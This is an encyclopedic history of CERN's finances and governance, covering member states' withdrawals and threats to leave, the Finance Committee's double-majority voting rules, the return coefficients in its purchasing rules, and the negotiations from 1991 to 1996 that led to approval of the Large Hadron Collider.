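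Physicists rejected the initial energy of 150 GeV as too low to compete with the American machine, and CERN enlarged the ring. On 4 December 1970 Margaret Thatcher, then Britain's education and science secretary, announced that Britain would join, bringing the number of participating states to seven. The Council considered seven too few for such an important programme, and several governments, including Britain's, wanted every member to take part. The Council adjourned. On 19 February 1971 the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden joined, and the Council approved the programme with ten of its twelve members participating, all except Denmark and Greece.

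Britain thus entered a project that cost about half as much as the one it had turned down. Its refusal was probably only one of several causes of the redesign. One of Adams's aims was a budget that every member state could accept, including those that had stayed out, and *The European 300 GeV Programme* (Adams, 1971) lists cost first among the reasons the earlier plan failed. But he produced the cheaper plan after the quarrel over sites, in which Britain was no longer a party, and a Conservative government had replaced Labour in the meantime.

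Germany did not get the laboratory at Drensteinfurt, but no other state got it either. CERN also adopted the separate bending and focusing magnets of Robert Wilson's design, whose new ideas the German committee had contrasted with CERN's. Pestre reports that Goldsmith and Shaw read Germany's conduct in January 1970 as a signal that the country, which paid the most, would no longer accept less consideration than Britain or France. Its payments gave it no additional votes in the Council. For the other states, the main consequence was delay. The American machine was starting up in 1971, whereas CERN's did not reach 400 GeV until June 1976.

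### The amendment of 1971

The Council had adopted the text of the amended Convention in December 1967. No state voted against it, though Germany, Spain and the Scandinavian countries abstained. Every member then had to accept the amendment in writing, which took three years. It came into force on 17 January 1971, a month before the Council approved the accelerator it had been written for.

The amended Convention allows CERN to have several laboratories and divides its work into programmes that states join, pay for and vote on separately. Each state tells the President of the Council in writing which programmes it will join. Under the English text in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernfysisch onderzoek* (1969), a state can leave one programme and remain in CERN. The notice period is the same as for leaving the organisation, and any minimum period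 applies. A state that joins a programme late must pay towards the capital already spent on it, which discourages governments from waiting until others have taken the risk.

The original treaty already allowed a state to stay out of a new machine, and Britain relied on that right in 1968. Pestre stresses that the amendment's drafters deliberately kept the principle because it prevented one or two reluctant states from blocking everyone else. The amendment extended the principle to a second laboratory and spelled out the terms. The drafters also introduced the two-thirds majority for the yearly budget but did not add a national veto, although Europe's rocket and space organisations had adopted more restrictive procedures a few years earlier.

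Denmark and Greece used their right to stay out at once, without the consequences that followed Britain's refusal. Their founding shares totalled less than 3.5%, and the ten other states went ahead without them. Every member has the same formal right to stay out, but in practice using it forces the others to reconsider only if they cannot easily replace the missing money.

It also applies to one programme at a time, so it could not help a government that wanted to pay less for CERN as a whole, as Britain did in the 1980s.

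### Britain's review of its membership, 1984–1988

Britain paid its CERN subscription from the general budget of its Science and Engineering Research Council, so any increase left less for other sciences. Two increases close together made CERN about a third more expensive in pounds. Herwig Schopper, CERN's Director-General at the time, explained in Physics Today's *British particle physicists reject proposed cuts for CERN* (1985) that a new scale based on more recent incomes had raised the British contribution by about 15%, and the fall of the pound against the Swiss franc had raised it by another 15%. Schopper thought Britain should pay for CERN from a separate budget, as many other members did.

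In March 1984 Britain's research councils asked a committee under John Kendrew, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to review the country's particle physics. None of the committee's members was a particle physicist, though it had one as a consultant. Its report of June 1985 praised CERN's work at length and ruled out leaving before the end of 1989, when CERN was due to finish its next accelerator, the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP). But the committee found other sciences so short of money that it recommended cutting Britain's spending on particle physics, including the subscription to CERN, by at least 25% by 1991. The government told Parliament that the committee's advice was to stay beyond 1989 only "at a significantly lower cost" (Hansard (1985)).

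The income formula fixes the proportions in which states pay, so Britain could save a quarter of its contribution only if CERN cut its whole budget by a quarter or the Council moved some of Britain's share onto other members. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, the committee's consultant, pointed out on the day of publication that new members were unlikely to make up the shortfall by 1991. He said the claim that CERN could absorb such a cut and remain world-class was "false".

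CERN would also have lost less money if Britain had left than if the laboratory had accepted the cuts Britain was asking for. Britain paid less than a quarter of the budget, so a 25% cut in every member's contribution would have reduced the budget more than Britain's departure, as long as the other members kept paying the same amounts. Physics Today reported that CERN would prefer a withdrawal if it had to choose. John Dowell, a British delegate, found no support for drastic cuts at the Council in June 1985. He planned to warn his minister that for Britain to insist on them would be "tantamount to announcing its withdrawal".

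In a minute to Thatcher, *Review of High Energy Particle Physics (HEPP)*, the Foreign Secretary, Geoffrey Howe, worried that other governments would see the review as Britain's first step towards leaving CERN and as a lack of commitment to European collaboration.

Britain next asked for an inquiry into CERN itself. At an extraordinary session in February 1986, the Council agreed unanimously to appoint outside experts to consider how CERN could work most cost-effectively at different levels of funding. The other members accepted the review without endorsing the 25% cut, which appears only in a footnote to the resolution, as a request from the British delegation that the Council's President promised to pass on (Hansard (1986)).

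The French physicist Anatole Abragam chaired the group. In its interim findings of June 1987, the group severely criticised CERN's management, accounts and personnel policy, and urged the laboratory to cut 500 of its 3,500 staff within two years. But it had found no savings large enough to satisfy Britain, as Turney reported in *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings*. British science advisers had meanwhile told their minister that they "would have no option" but to recommend leaving CERN at some point if Britain's contribution did not fall substantially, according to The Scientist's *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN*.

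The Council acted on the final report in June 1988. It offered early retirement, hoping that about 200 employees would leave, and CERN eventually granted it to 230. The Council also planned to cut the staff to 2,950 by the end of 1996, but rejected a proposal to create a separate class of staff under local social security. It adopted a new method of calculating contributions, starting in 1990. Physics Today reported that this would lower Britain's contribution in the near term, mainly at Italy's expense. Britain wanted the new method to start a year earlier but did not get its way. The Convention's income rule did not change, so the new method must have changed how CERN turned national statistics into shares.

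The new method was a much easier concession than a budget cut because it did not reduce the laboratory's funding or require unanimity. Two-thirds of the member states could adopt a scale that raised Italy's share even if Italy objected. In December 1988 the British government announced that it would stay, citing "sufficient progress" on the reforms, and in other statements to Parliament it listed the new scale among its reasons for satisfaction (Hansard (1988)).

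### How much a threat to leave was worth

Britain had asked for a 25% cut in its contribution. After three and a half years it had won a reduction in CERN's staff and a somewhat lower share of the contributions. This was more than one vote out of 14 would normally bring, but the 25% cut was out of reach because of a limit that applies to any member. As long as the other members care mainly about the laboratory's budget, a state can hope to win a general budget cut no larger than its own share of the contributions, since the others would do better to let it leave than to accept a larger one.

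Large contributors had more leverage when they refused to join a new programme than when they threatened to leave CERN. Even if votes had been weighted by contribution in 1968, Britain's quarter could not have blocked a decision that needed two-thirds. By staying out, Britain forced a smaller project without needing allies. It also kept its seat at CERN and its access to the existing machines, so it lost little by refusing, which made the refusal credible. Leaving altogether would have meant giving up LEP just as it was finished, after years of paying for it.

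Both methods could slow or stop decisions but not dictate them. Germany could stop the choice of a site but could not bring the laboratory to Drensteinfurt, and Britain could not make the Council adopt the budget it wanted. Withdrawing or threatening to withdraw was therefore a slow and only partial substitute for extra votes. The large contributors seem to have found it insufficient, since in 1991 the Council introduced voting by contribution in the Finance Committee, and Germany later pressed for financial concessions over CERN's next collider.

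A small payer can leave as easily as a large one, but the other members have less reason to prevent it. If the budget stays the same, everyone else's bill rises by a third when a state that pays a quarter of the contributions leaves, but by only about 2% when the state pays 2%. Spain's experience fits this, since it obtained discounts while it was asking for temporary help and nothing more once it gave notice.

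In May 2009, Austria's science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would leave CERN. The subscription of about €20 million a year took up 70% of Austria's money for international research institutes, but it was a small part of CERN's budget. Hahn wanted to spend the money on other European projects. He called the departure a "pause" and hoped for a new form of cooperation, noting that some 30 states already worked with CERN without being members. Because CERN publishes its results, a country that stops paying can still read them.

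Giving notice in 2009 would have ended Austria's membership at the end of 2010. But Chancellor Werner Faymann overruled Hahn later in May, and CERN's *Our Member States* lists Austria as a member without a break since 1959. CERN's list of Council resolutions contains none from 2009 or 2010 on Austria's contribution, so Austria apparently stayed on its existing terms.

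## How large contributors are protected

Large contributors can resist CERN's budget without threatening to leave. Since December 1991, the Finance Committee has counted some votes twice, once by state and once by contribution, and a proposal must pass both counts to get the committee's recommendation. CERN calls this a double majority. In 2026, Germany and any one of Britain, France and Italy can together deny the budget that recommendation, even if the other 23 states support it. Only the Council strictly separates votes from contributions, though CERN as a whole is known for doing so.

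The Convention also allows a cap on any state's share and reductions for states in difficulty. CERN's purchasing rules steer contracts towards states whose firms have won few of them. These measures protect large contributors less than the financial majority does, and some help small contributors more than large ones.

### How the rule developed

Under CERN's original treaty, the Finance Committee had representatives of only five member states, so counting the committee's votes by contribution would have left out most of the contributors. By 1991 every member state had a seat on it.

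The first resolution on a double majority in CERN's list of resolutions is dated 20 December 1991. At the same session, the Council passed resolutions on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which it had not yet approved, and on the accession of Czechoslovakia. Both subjects gave large contributors a reason to want more say, because the collider would be expensive and the countries joining from central Europe added votes but little money. CERN grew from 14 members in 1988 to 19 by the end of 1994.

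In the lecture *The Large Hadron Collider*, Evans (2011), the engineer who led the collider's construction, recalled that Germany and Britain pushed for the change because they wanted large contributors to "keep control". The lecture places the change after December 1993, two years later than CERN's list does, so it is probably more reliable on the motive than on the date.

The Council revised the rule on 16 December 1994, the day it approved the LHC, which Germany and Britain had held up that June. CERN's draft from a few days earlier set the financial majority at two-thirds of the member states' contributions, but the Council adopted 70%. CERN's research director reported that figure the following month in *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge* (Foà, 1995), a summary of the decision, and the committee still uses it. The draft revised articles 3 and 4 of the 1991 resolution, which in the new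 text contain the percentage and the period for which the rule applies. If the numbering had not changed, the principle and the list of decisions it covered date from 1991.

Opponents need more than a third of the contributions to block a proposal under a two-thirds threshold, and more than 30% under a 70% threshold. At 2026 shares, Germany and Italy are the only pair of states that could block a proposal at 70% but not at two-thirds.

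The 1994 rule covered the yearly budget, the index that adjusts it for changes in costs, and the "Bannier procedure", CERN's older name for planning its spending several years ahead. The rule soon caused arguments, and in November 1999 the Finance Committee discussed how to interpret it, as CERN's *Majorities and voting in the Finance Committee* (2000) records. A group then studied the rules so that they would no longer be "open to controversy", according to CERN's *Working group on majorities and voting in the Finance Committee* (2000).

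The 1994 draft counted contributions "according to the scale of contributions in force" but did not mention states that abstain or are absent. The present rules treat abstention and absence differently, a distinction that may well come from the clarification of 2000.

In June 2002 the Council extended the double majority to almost everything else the Finance Committee decides or recommends, but with a lower threshold of 51% of the contributions of all member states. It exempted the award of contracts and the separate components of the cost index. CERN's *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure* cites the expected growth in membership as one reason for the change. The Committee of Council, a preparatory body, had endorsed the proposal in December 2001 and the Finance Committee in March 2002, according to CERN's *Voting Rules* (2002).

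The 2002 rule was supposed to last only until CERN had finished building the LHC. The collider first ran in 2008, but the 51% requirement is still in force.

### The two tests in use today

The current version is in an annex to the Finance Committee's terms of reference, which CERN revised in 2022. The table groups the decisions by the majority each one needs.

| Matter before the Finance Committee | States in favour | Contributions of the states in favour |
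|---|---|---|
| Contract awards; changes to service contracts; components of the cost index | Simple majority of those voting | No requirement |
| The committee's own terms of reference | Two-thirds of all member states | No requirement |
| Annual Progress Report; financial statements; pension fund accounts and rules; health insurance | Simple majority of those voting | 51% of all contributions |
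| Staff rules; scale of contributions | Two-thirds of all member states | 51% of all contributions |
| Medium-Term Plan | Simple majority of those voting | 70% of the contributions of states present, and 51% of all contributions |
| Budget | Two-thirds of those voting | The same |
| Projects outside the Medium-Term Plan | Two-thirds of all member states | The same |

The Medium-Term Plan sets out CERN's activities and spending for several years. The 70% test therefore applies when the committee considers CERN's future spending, and the 51% test mostly when it considers accounts and conditions of employment. The Council added projects outside the plan, which could include a new collider, later than the other two kinds of decision.

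The last column of the table applies only in the Finance Committee. The cover of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) lists the majorities the report needed in June 2026. To recommend it on 24 June, the Finance Committee needed a simple majority of the states voting and at least 51% of all contributions, while the Council needed only the simple majority on 25 June.

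### Which states can block in 2026

For a proposal under the stricter test, the contributions of the states in favour must satisfy two conditions:

contributions in favour ÷ contributions of states present ≥ 70%

contributions in favour ÷ contributions of all member states ≥ 51%

If all 25 states attend, any proposal that meets the first condition also meets the second. In that case, states that together provide more than 30% of the contributions can block a proposal by voting against it or abstaining. The next table applies this to CERN's contribution shares for 2026.

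| States not in favour | Their share (%) | Share in favour (%) | Financial majority reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and the United Kingdom | 35.5 | 64.5 | No |
| Germany and France | 33.4 | 66.6 | No |
| Germany and Italy | 30.1 | 69.9 | No |
| The 19 smallest payers | 29.8 | 70.2 | Yes |
| The United Kingdom and France | 28.0 | 72.0 | Yes |
| Germany and Spain | 27.5 | 72.5 | Yes |
| Germany | 20.4 | 79.6 | Yes |

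No state can block a decision alone, and two states can do so only if one of them is Germany. Britain and France together would need a third state. Austria's 2.1% share would be enough, but Denmark's 1.9% would not.

The 19 smallest payers, from Estonia to Switzerland, could not block a proposal on financial grounds even if they all opposed it. They would still defeat it in the count by state, because only six states would be in favour. The double majority gives large contributors a way to block proposals, and smaller states keep theirs. It does not help large contributors pass proposals. The six largest pay 70.2% of the budget, enough for the financial majority if everyone attends, but they would need the votes of at least 11 more states to recommend a project outside the Medium-Term Plan.

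Germany and Italy together pay 30.08%, just enough to block as a pair. A fall of a tenth of a percentage point in their combined share would end that ability. Changes of that size are common. Between CERN's scales for 2024 and 2026, Germany's share fell from 21.13% to 20.44% and France's fell from 13.43% to 12.96%.

The count by state ignores abstentions, but the financial count treats them as votes against. If Germany and Italy abstain on the budget and the other 23 states vote for it, the count by state is 23 to none, but the budget fails the financial count with 69.9%. Two governments can therefore block the committee's recommendation without voting against the budget.

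Staying away has a different effect, because the 70% test counts only the contributions of the states present. If Italy missed the meeting, Germany would have 22.6% of the contributions represented there and could not block on its own. Italy's absence could still help other opponents, since Britain and France would together have 31.0%, enough to block. Absences can reduce the support a proposal needs only so far, because the states in favour must always provide 51% of all contributions.

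Blocking is much harder where 51% is the only financial requirement. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5%, so the other 22 states pay 51.5% and could meet the requirement without them. To block a decision, the three would need a fourth state, which could be any except Estonia, Slovenia, Serbia and Bulgaria. If Slovakia joined them, the remaining states would have 50.99%.

This lower test matters most for the scale of contributions. The 17 smallest payers, which together provide 22.7% of contributions, have enough votes in the Council to adopt a new scale, so in principle they could move costs onto the other eight. But they could not get the Finance Committee to recommend it, because their combined share is far short of the required 51%. This requirement did not exist in 1988, when the Council adopted a method that raised Italy's share.

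### Why the Council can still overrule the committee

Weighting votes in the Council would have required an amendment that every member state accepted, including the small states that stood to lose influence. A committee's terms of reference need approval from only two-thirds of all member states, which is presumably why votes are weighted in a committee instead.

The Convention does not require the Council to follow the committee's recommendations. The Council acknowledged this in its 2002 resolution, but added that it had never taken a decision that contradicted one and that "it is desirable that this practice continue". The practice had therefore survived the dispute over the LHC, though the resolution does not show whether it has continued since 2002.

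After the committee has refused a proposal twice, the Council may vote on it. None of the majorities CERN lists for the Council depends on contributions, so if Germany and Britain twice kept the committee from recommending a budget, the Council could still adopt it by a two-thirds majority of the states voting.

The other states would have good reasons not to outvote Germany and Britain. Both would still owe their shares of the budget they had opposed, but they would keep their votes until they were about two years behind on payments, and either could leave with one to two years' notice. If they stopped paying or left, the other states would have to find up to 35.5% of the budget elsewhere or cut the programme. This dependence protects large contributors at least as much as the committee's rules do. The financial majority rule makes their objection known before the Council commits itself,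 and gives management a reason to change the proposal.

Member states could also abolish the rule without a financial majority. The cover of CERN's *Mandat du Comité des finances* (2022) shows that the Finance Committee and the Council each needed two-thirds of all member states, but no financial majority, to approve the current terms of reference in September 2022. The 17 states that pay least could therefore remove the rule against the wishes of the eight that pay most of the budget.

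CERN's published resolutions show no attempt by small states to remove the 51% requirement. The Council kept it after the LHC was finished, when it could have let the rule lapse. Small states may value the rule because it makes large contributors more willing to commit money. They may also expect it to matter rarely, since the committee aims for consensus and formally counts votes only as a last resort.

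### The cap on one state's share

The 1953 treaty capped each state's share of contributions at 25%, and the Council could not vote to raise the cap. The cap did not cover supplementary programmes, however. If some states stayed out of such a programme, the Council had to divide its cost among the participants according to income, even if one state's share exceeded 25%. A large contributor was therefore guaranteed a limit on its share of the cost of the first laboratory, but not of any later machine that other states declined to fund.

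The 1971 amendment removed the 25% figure from the Convention. CERN's current text allows a cap on contributions to any programme but does not guarantee one, because a large contributor now needs 16 other states to agree to a limit that would leave them paying the difference.

The old limit would make no difference in 2026, when the largest share, Germany's, is 20.4%. A cap would lower a member's bill only if it were below that figure. A 20% cap, for example, would save Germany about CHF 5.4 million a year, which the other members would have to pay. If the capped shares also counted as financial weights, Germany and Italy's combined weight would fall to 29.7%, and the two could no longer block the budget by themselves. A cap may therefore reduce a large contributor's influence in the Finance Committee as well as its bill.

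### Reduced contributions

The 1953 text gave the Council the power to adjust a state's contribution for special circumstances, and the 1971 amendment added low national income per head as an example. Most states that have benefited are small or poor, but Germany obtained a reduction in the 1990s, after reunification.

Greece had one of the largest reductions. The Council let it keep paying 40% of its full assessed contribution for 1994, under CERN's *Resolution on the Greek Contribution* (1993). Greece had not paid even the reduced amount in full, and the Council expected it to clear the debt within 18 months. Earlier attempts to discuss the contribution level had failed, so the Council authorised its President and the Director-General to negotiate directly with the Greek government. The Council wanted the contribution to start rising in 1995 and to reach the full rate as soon as practicable.

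The Council thus treated the reduction as temporary, as it had with Spain in the 1960s, but set no final date. It was stricter with the four central European members that joined in the early 1990s. In December 1994 it decided that the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia should reach 40% of their full contributions in 1998 and the full rate in 2002 (CERN, 1994). This was a delay for Poland, which was originally due to pay in full from 2000, according to CERN's *Resolution on the Contribution of Poland*.

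A state with a reduction keeps its full vote in the Council, but under the 2002 resolution the reduction lowers its financial weight, the percentage that counts towards the 51%. Any contribution still unpaid from earlier years also lowers it. If Greece paid at the 40% rate in 2026, its weight would be about 0.4% instead of 1.0%. This hardly affects a vote when the state is small, but a 10% reduction for a large contributor such as Germany would lower its weight by about two percentage points, as much as Austria's entire share.

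A state in arrears therefore starts to lose financial weight in the Finance Committee well before it would lose its vote in the Council.

### Purchasing rules

Governments also look at how much of their contribution comes back as orders for their industry. CERN measures this with a "return coefficient", which CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* defines as follows for supply contracts:

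return coefficient = state's share of the value of supply contracts ÷ state's share of contributions to the budget

A state with a coefficient below 1 is "poorly balanced". If German factories won 15% of the orders by value in 2026, Germany's coefficient would be about 0.73. CERN assigns an order to the country where the product was made or last substantially transformed, regardless of the company's nationality, so an order that a German firm fills from a Czech factory counts as Czech.

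Under CERN's alignment rule, a bidder from a poorly balanced state can get the chance to match a lower offer from a well-balanced one. CERN can also limit some calls for tender to firms from certain states. The status of each state for supply contracts from March 2026 to February 2027 is as follows:

| Status for supply contracts | Member states |
|---|---|
| Well balanced | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Italy, Spain, Switzerland |
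| Poorly balanced and eligible for limited tendering | Austria, Belgium, Greece, Israel, Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Poorly balanced but not eligible for limited tendering | Denmark, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Serbia, Slovakia |

The 18 poorly balanced members pay 64.7% of the budget. They include the two largest contributors, Germany and Britain, but also Slovenia and Serbia, so the rules favour states of any size that receive few orders relative to what they pay. Small states can easily move between the groups. Estonia needs only 0.17% of the orders to be well balanced, which a few contracts could provide, whereas Germany needs more than a fifth.

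CERN keeps a separate list for long-term services performed on its site, such as maintenance. Britain, Denmark and Slovakia are well balanced on this list, while Italy, the Czech Republic and Estonia are not. The two host states, France and Switzerland, are well balanced on both lists, as is Spain. This is unsurprising for the host states, since many service firms and their workers are nearby.

Germany is poorly balanced on both lists. Its contribution gives it no extra say over individual contracts, because the Finance Committee awards them by a simple majority of states and does not require a financial majority.

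## The approval of the Large Hadron Collider, 1991–1996

In June 1994, 17 of CERN's 19 member states voted to build the LHC, and the Convention required only 13 votes. The Council nevertheless waited six months for Germany and Britain, which together paid about 36% of the budget, to agree. It then approved a slower version of the project, and two years later it cut CERN's income because Germany wanted to pay less.

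### The resolution of 1991 and the proposal of 1993

In December 1991 delegates from the 16 member states agreed unanimously that the LHC was the "right machine" for particle physics and for CERN, but they committed no money. According to CERN Courier's *Early days* (2008), they wanted details of the cost, the technical risks and the role of other countries by the end of 1993, before moving towards a decision.

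Chris Llewellyn Smith, who was about to become Director-General, presented the plan in December 1993. CERN already had the 27-kilometre LEP tunnel and the smaller accelerators that would feed the new machine. He put the remaining cost at CHF 2,230 million in 1993 prices, more than three-quarters of it for superconducting magnets and their cooling, and expected to start the collider in 2002. CERN (1993) reported that an outside committee under Robert Aymar, a French research director, had found the design realistic. The committee also thought possible savings on the magnets and cooling were large enough that CERN could do without a contingency reserve.

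The plan cut CERN's other experiments to a minimum, apart from those at LEP, but it still required a larger budget. Evans recalled that Germany and Britain soon made clear they were very unlikely to agree to one.

The US Congress had just cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have been larger than the LHC. Luciano Maiani, an Italian delegate to the Council at the time, remembers in *The LHC Timeline* (2017) that several countries asked why they should pay for a collider if the Americans had given up on theirs. But the cancellation left many American physicists without a machine, so CERN could ask their government to pay for access to the LHC.

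### The session of June 1994

In April 1994 the Council adopted a preparatory resolution by 18 votes to none, with one abstention. According to CERN (1994), the Council hoped to decide by the end of June and wanted "general consensus" on the project and its financing. It also wanted the LHC to be part of the basic programme.

That last wish mattered a great deal to a reluctant government. According to CERN's *Draft Resolution Approval of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) Project*, in 1978 the Council had merged the parts of the basic programme, which every member must join, into a single programme. A state that did not want to pay for the LHC would apparently have had to leave CERN, rather than stay out of one machine as Britain did in 1968.

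The Council met on 24 June after a week of preparatory meetings. Its President, the French scientist Hubert Curien, asked for a vote only from the countries that were ready to decide. CERN (1994) listed 17 states in favour. Five of them (Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden) said their governments still had to confirm the vote. That left 12 unconditional votes, one short of the required 13, though nothing suggests that any of the five was likely to change its mind.

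Germany and Britain did not vote. Both told the Council that they were strongly committed to the project and would need only a short time, so the delegates left the session open.

Spain voted in favour while owing CHF 148 million for 1992 and 1993. At the same session the Council agreed that CERN would borrow this sum from banks, with Spain guaranteeing the repayments. It also reduced Spain's contribution by 40% for 1994, with smaller reductions each year until 1998. A large contributor could reasonably find it odd that a state this far behind on its contributions had an equal vote on new spending.

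### What Germany and Britain asked for

The main dispute was over what France and Switzerland should pay as host states. Germany and Britain argued that the hosts got more out of CERN's budget than other members did, and asked them for an extra CHF 290 million. This was 10% of the construction cost, which the British government now put at CHF 2.9 billion. The government told Parliament that 10% was the norm for large international facilities (Hansard, 1994).

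The hosts disputed the comparison. They pointed out that the examples, a synchrotron in Grenoble and a fusion experiment at Culham in England, were not true international organisations like CERN, and that nothing in CERN's Convention obliged a host to pay more. Physics Today (1994) reported that they first offered CHF 82 million and, when that failed, raised the offer to 138 million by the end of September. Germany had not said what sum it would accept. It had a general policy of not increasing its contributions to large international science projects, so it may have wanted the host payments mainly to keep its own bill down.

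Germany and Britain also wanted to limit how fast contributions could grow. According to Evans, they wanted CERN to plan for inflation of 2% a year but raise contributions by only 1%, so that the contributions would lose about 1% of their value annually. Britain had already assumed similar growth in July 1994, when it forecast that its payments to CERN would rise from £61.0 million in 1995–96 to £64.5 million in 2000–01, or about 1% a year (Hansard 1994).

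The third issue was voting. In July 1994 Baroness Blatch, a British minister, complained in the House of Lords that ten nations that together paid 8% of CERN's funds could vote to increase spending, while four nations paid 70%. She added that such matters were close to being resolved (Hansard, 1994). Ten was a simple majority of the 19 members, but the budget needed two-thirds, so she may have been thinking of the yearly adjustment for rising costs.

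### Why 17 votes were not enough

The Council seems to have chosen to wait in June 1994, although Evans says that Germany and Britain blocked the LHC through the new double majority. Their contributions were large enough to do so. Germany paid 22.5% of the budget and Britain 13.6%, leaving the other 17 states with 63.9%, which is below both two-thirds and the later threshold of 70%. But the double majority applied to Finance Committee recommendations, not to Council votes. CERN's announcement does not mention a failed count of contributions, and Curien had not asked the two states to vote. A month later, a British minister complained that small payers could outvote large ones, which would be strange if the rule had just stopped the project. The rule may still have strengthened the two states' position without being applied.

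Llewellyn Smith explained such restraint in 1996, when the same two governments were asking for a smaller budget. They paid more than a third of the budget, so "outvoting them wouldn't lead to a stable solution", he said in Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now—and Pay for It Later* (1997).

The same reasoning applied in 1994. The Council could approve a collider in a single vote, but it would then have to fund the project through a decade of annual budgets, and two outvoted governments could resist each one. If the Council overrode their objections, other countries would also see that the project's largest funder did not support it. Physicists in the United States and Japan could not get money from their own governments while the Europeans disagreed. Hirotaka Sugawara, the head of Japan's particle physics laboratory, warned that interest outside Europe might fade.

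CERN's management had tried to reassure the large contributors before the June session. Its draft resolutions would have fixed estimates of the members' contributions for five years ahead. Two-thirds of the states voting could have lowered these estimates, but any member, however small, could have vetoed an increase beyond adjustments for rising costs. The December package contained no such veto and relied instead on the financial majority, which gave blocking power only to states that paid a large share.

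### The agreement of 16 December 1994

The Council formally approved the LHC at the session it had opened in June. The agenda for 16 December, CERN's *Council* (1994), lists the end of that session and then the start of the next one on the same day. CERN (1994) announced that the delegates had agreed by consensus, while Dydak and Jenni (1994) described a unanimous vote in *LHC has been approved today*, a message to fellow physicists. On either account, no member state objected.

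| Issue | What Germany and Britain had sought | What the Council agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra payments by France and Switzerland | CHF 290 million | About CHF 200 million, as voluntary contributions |
| Growth of members' contributions | 1% a year, with inflation assumed to be 2% | No increase in 1995–1997, then 1% a year |
| Votes on spending | Protection against being outvoted by small payers | A 70% financial majority in the Finance Committee |

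The Council also kept Germany's share at 22.5% until the end of 1998. Germany had first asked for a reduction in November 1992, citing special circumstances, and the Council had agreed the next month. CERN's *Draft Resolution on the Contribution of Germany* also mentions a German letter about the LHC and CERN's finances dated 15 November 1994, a month before the decision, so the reduction was part of the same bargain. Times Higher Education later put the reduction at 10% of what Germany would otherwise have paid, which implies a normal share of 25% and a saving of roughly CHF 23 million a year.

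The compromise on host payments let both sides keep their principles. France and Switzerland agreed to let their contributions grow by 2% a year while the other members' grew by 1%, instead of paying a fixed charge for hosting CERN. According to Foà, this was worth about CHF 200 million, some 7% of the cost that Britain had cited. Because the payments were voluntary, CERN could not easily treat them as a precedent for its next machine.

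The limit on the growth of contributions was probably worth more to Germany and Britain than anything the hosts paid. With inflation at 2%, a three-year freeze followed by increases of 1% a year would leave contributions about 12% below their 1994 value in real terms by 2004, and about 15% below by 2008. CERN expected to reduce its staff from 3,000 to 2,300 within ten years.

CERN could not build the full machine by 2004 with this money, so Llewellyn Smith and Evans proposed to install only two-thirds of the main bending magnets at first. Adams had made a similar offer for the 300 GeV accelerator. Fewer magnets can keep protons on course around the ring only at lower energy. The collider would therefore start in 2004 with collisions at 10 teraelectronvolts (TeV, a thousand GeV) and reach the full 14 TeV in 2008, after CERN had added the remaining magnets.

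Maiani recalls that many people doubted this could be done, because the cooling system was so complicated, and saw it as a temporary solution. It was still politically useful, because the members could approve a project they could afford without outside help, and CERN had until 1997 to find the money for the proper version. Maiani also thinks a successful prototype magnet helped persuade Germany. He guesses that Björn Wiik, the head of Germany's accelerator laboratory, had doubted whether magnets with two beam channels would work.

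### Money from countries without a vote

Non-member states had no vote on the LHC, but under the agreement their contributions would determine how quickly CERN built it. If they had promised enough by 1997, the Council could return to building the whole machine at once. Potter (1996) explained in *LHC Design Near Final* that CERN could not settle a detailed construction schedule until then.

CERN's negotiators needed less time than the Council had allowed. According to CERN (1996), they had obtained the following commitments by December 1996, although Japan's parliament had yet to approve the second part of its payment and the American agreement was still unsigned.

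| Country | Commitment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $530 million | About $200 million for the collider, the rest for its two largest detectors |
| Japan | 8.85 billion yen | The collider |
| Russia | CHF 134 million | Half for the collider, half for detectors |
| Canada | 30 million Canadian dollars, in kind | The collider |
| India | $12.5 million | The collider |

At the exchange rates of the time, the sums for the collider alone came to a little under CHF 500 million, while Physics Today now put its cost at 2.6 billion. On 20 December 1996 the Council decided to build the LHC in a single stage and start it in 2005. Physicists would get full-energy collisions three years earlier than under the 1994 plan. This was also cheaper overall, and CERN would not have to stop the machine to add magnets.

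The non-member states that contributed got access for their physicists, orders for their industries and a part in some discussions. Access was the most valuable of these. CERN had traditionally let foreign physicists use its accelerators without charging their governments for the machines, though their institutes shared the cost of detectors. In April 1994 the Council ended this practice for the LHC and required a contribution from any non-member state whose physicists used it on a significant scale.

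Much of the money was spent in the countries that gave it. The American contribution was in kind, and the American Institute of Physics reported that the US Department of Energy intended to spend it on American goods and services wherever practical. American laboratories built focusing magnets, partly with equipment they had acquired for the cancelled collider. Japanese firms received orders for some of the superconducting cable.

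Japan became an observer at the Council in 1995, and CERN promised the United States the same status once the agreement between them was final. Both could also join discussions of the LHC in the Committee of Council, which prepared the Council's decisions, but they could not vote. The United States paid more towards the LHC and its detectors than most member states could have contributed, yet it does not seem to have asked for a vote. Its contribution was for one machine, whereas a member pays a share of CERN's whole budget with no end date.

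### Germany's demand for a reduction in 1996

In the summer of 1996 Germany announced that it intended to cut its contribution by 8% to 9%, again citing the cost of reunification. Many other delegates suspected that the government wanted to reduce its spending in time for the European single currency. Times Higher Education reported that Germany called its position non-negotiable.

The other members refused to give Germany a second special reduction while the first still had two years to run, and said that any cut should apply to everyone. Britain was the first to ask for the same treatment. As Evans notes, its science minister had written during the earlier negotiations that the terms were "reasonable, fair and sustainable". Germany then threatened to withdraw from CERN and rejoin on different conditions. Hans Eschelbacher, a German delegate, later told Physics Today that Germany had never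 wanted to leave, only to change its status.

The Council agreed to general cuts, measured against the contributions it had foreseen in 1994:

| Years | Reduction in every member's contribution |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 7.5% |
| 1998–2000 | 8.5% |
| From 2001 | 9.3% |

This was slightly less than Germany had wanted. Maiani puts CERN's total loss over the construction period at CHF 600–700 million, more than the non-members had promised for the collider.

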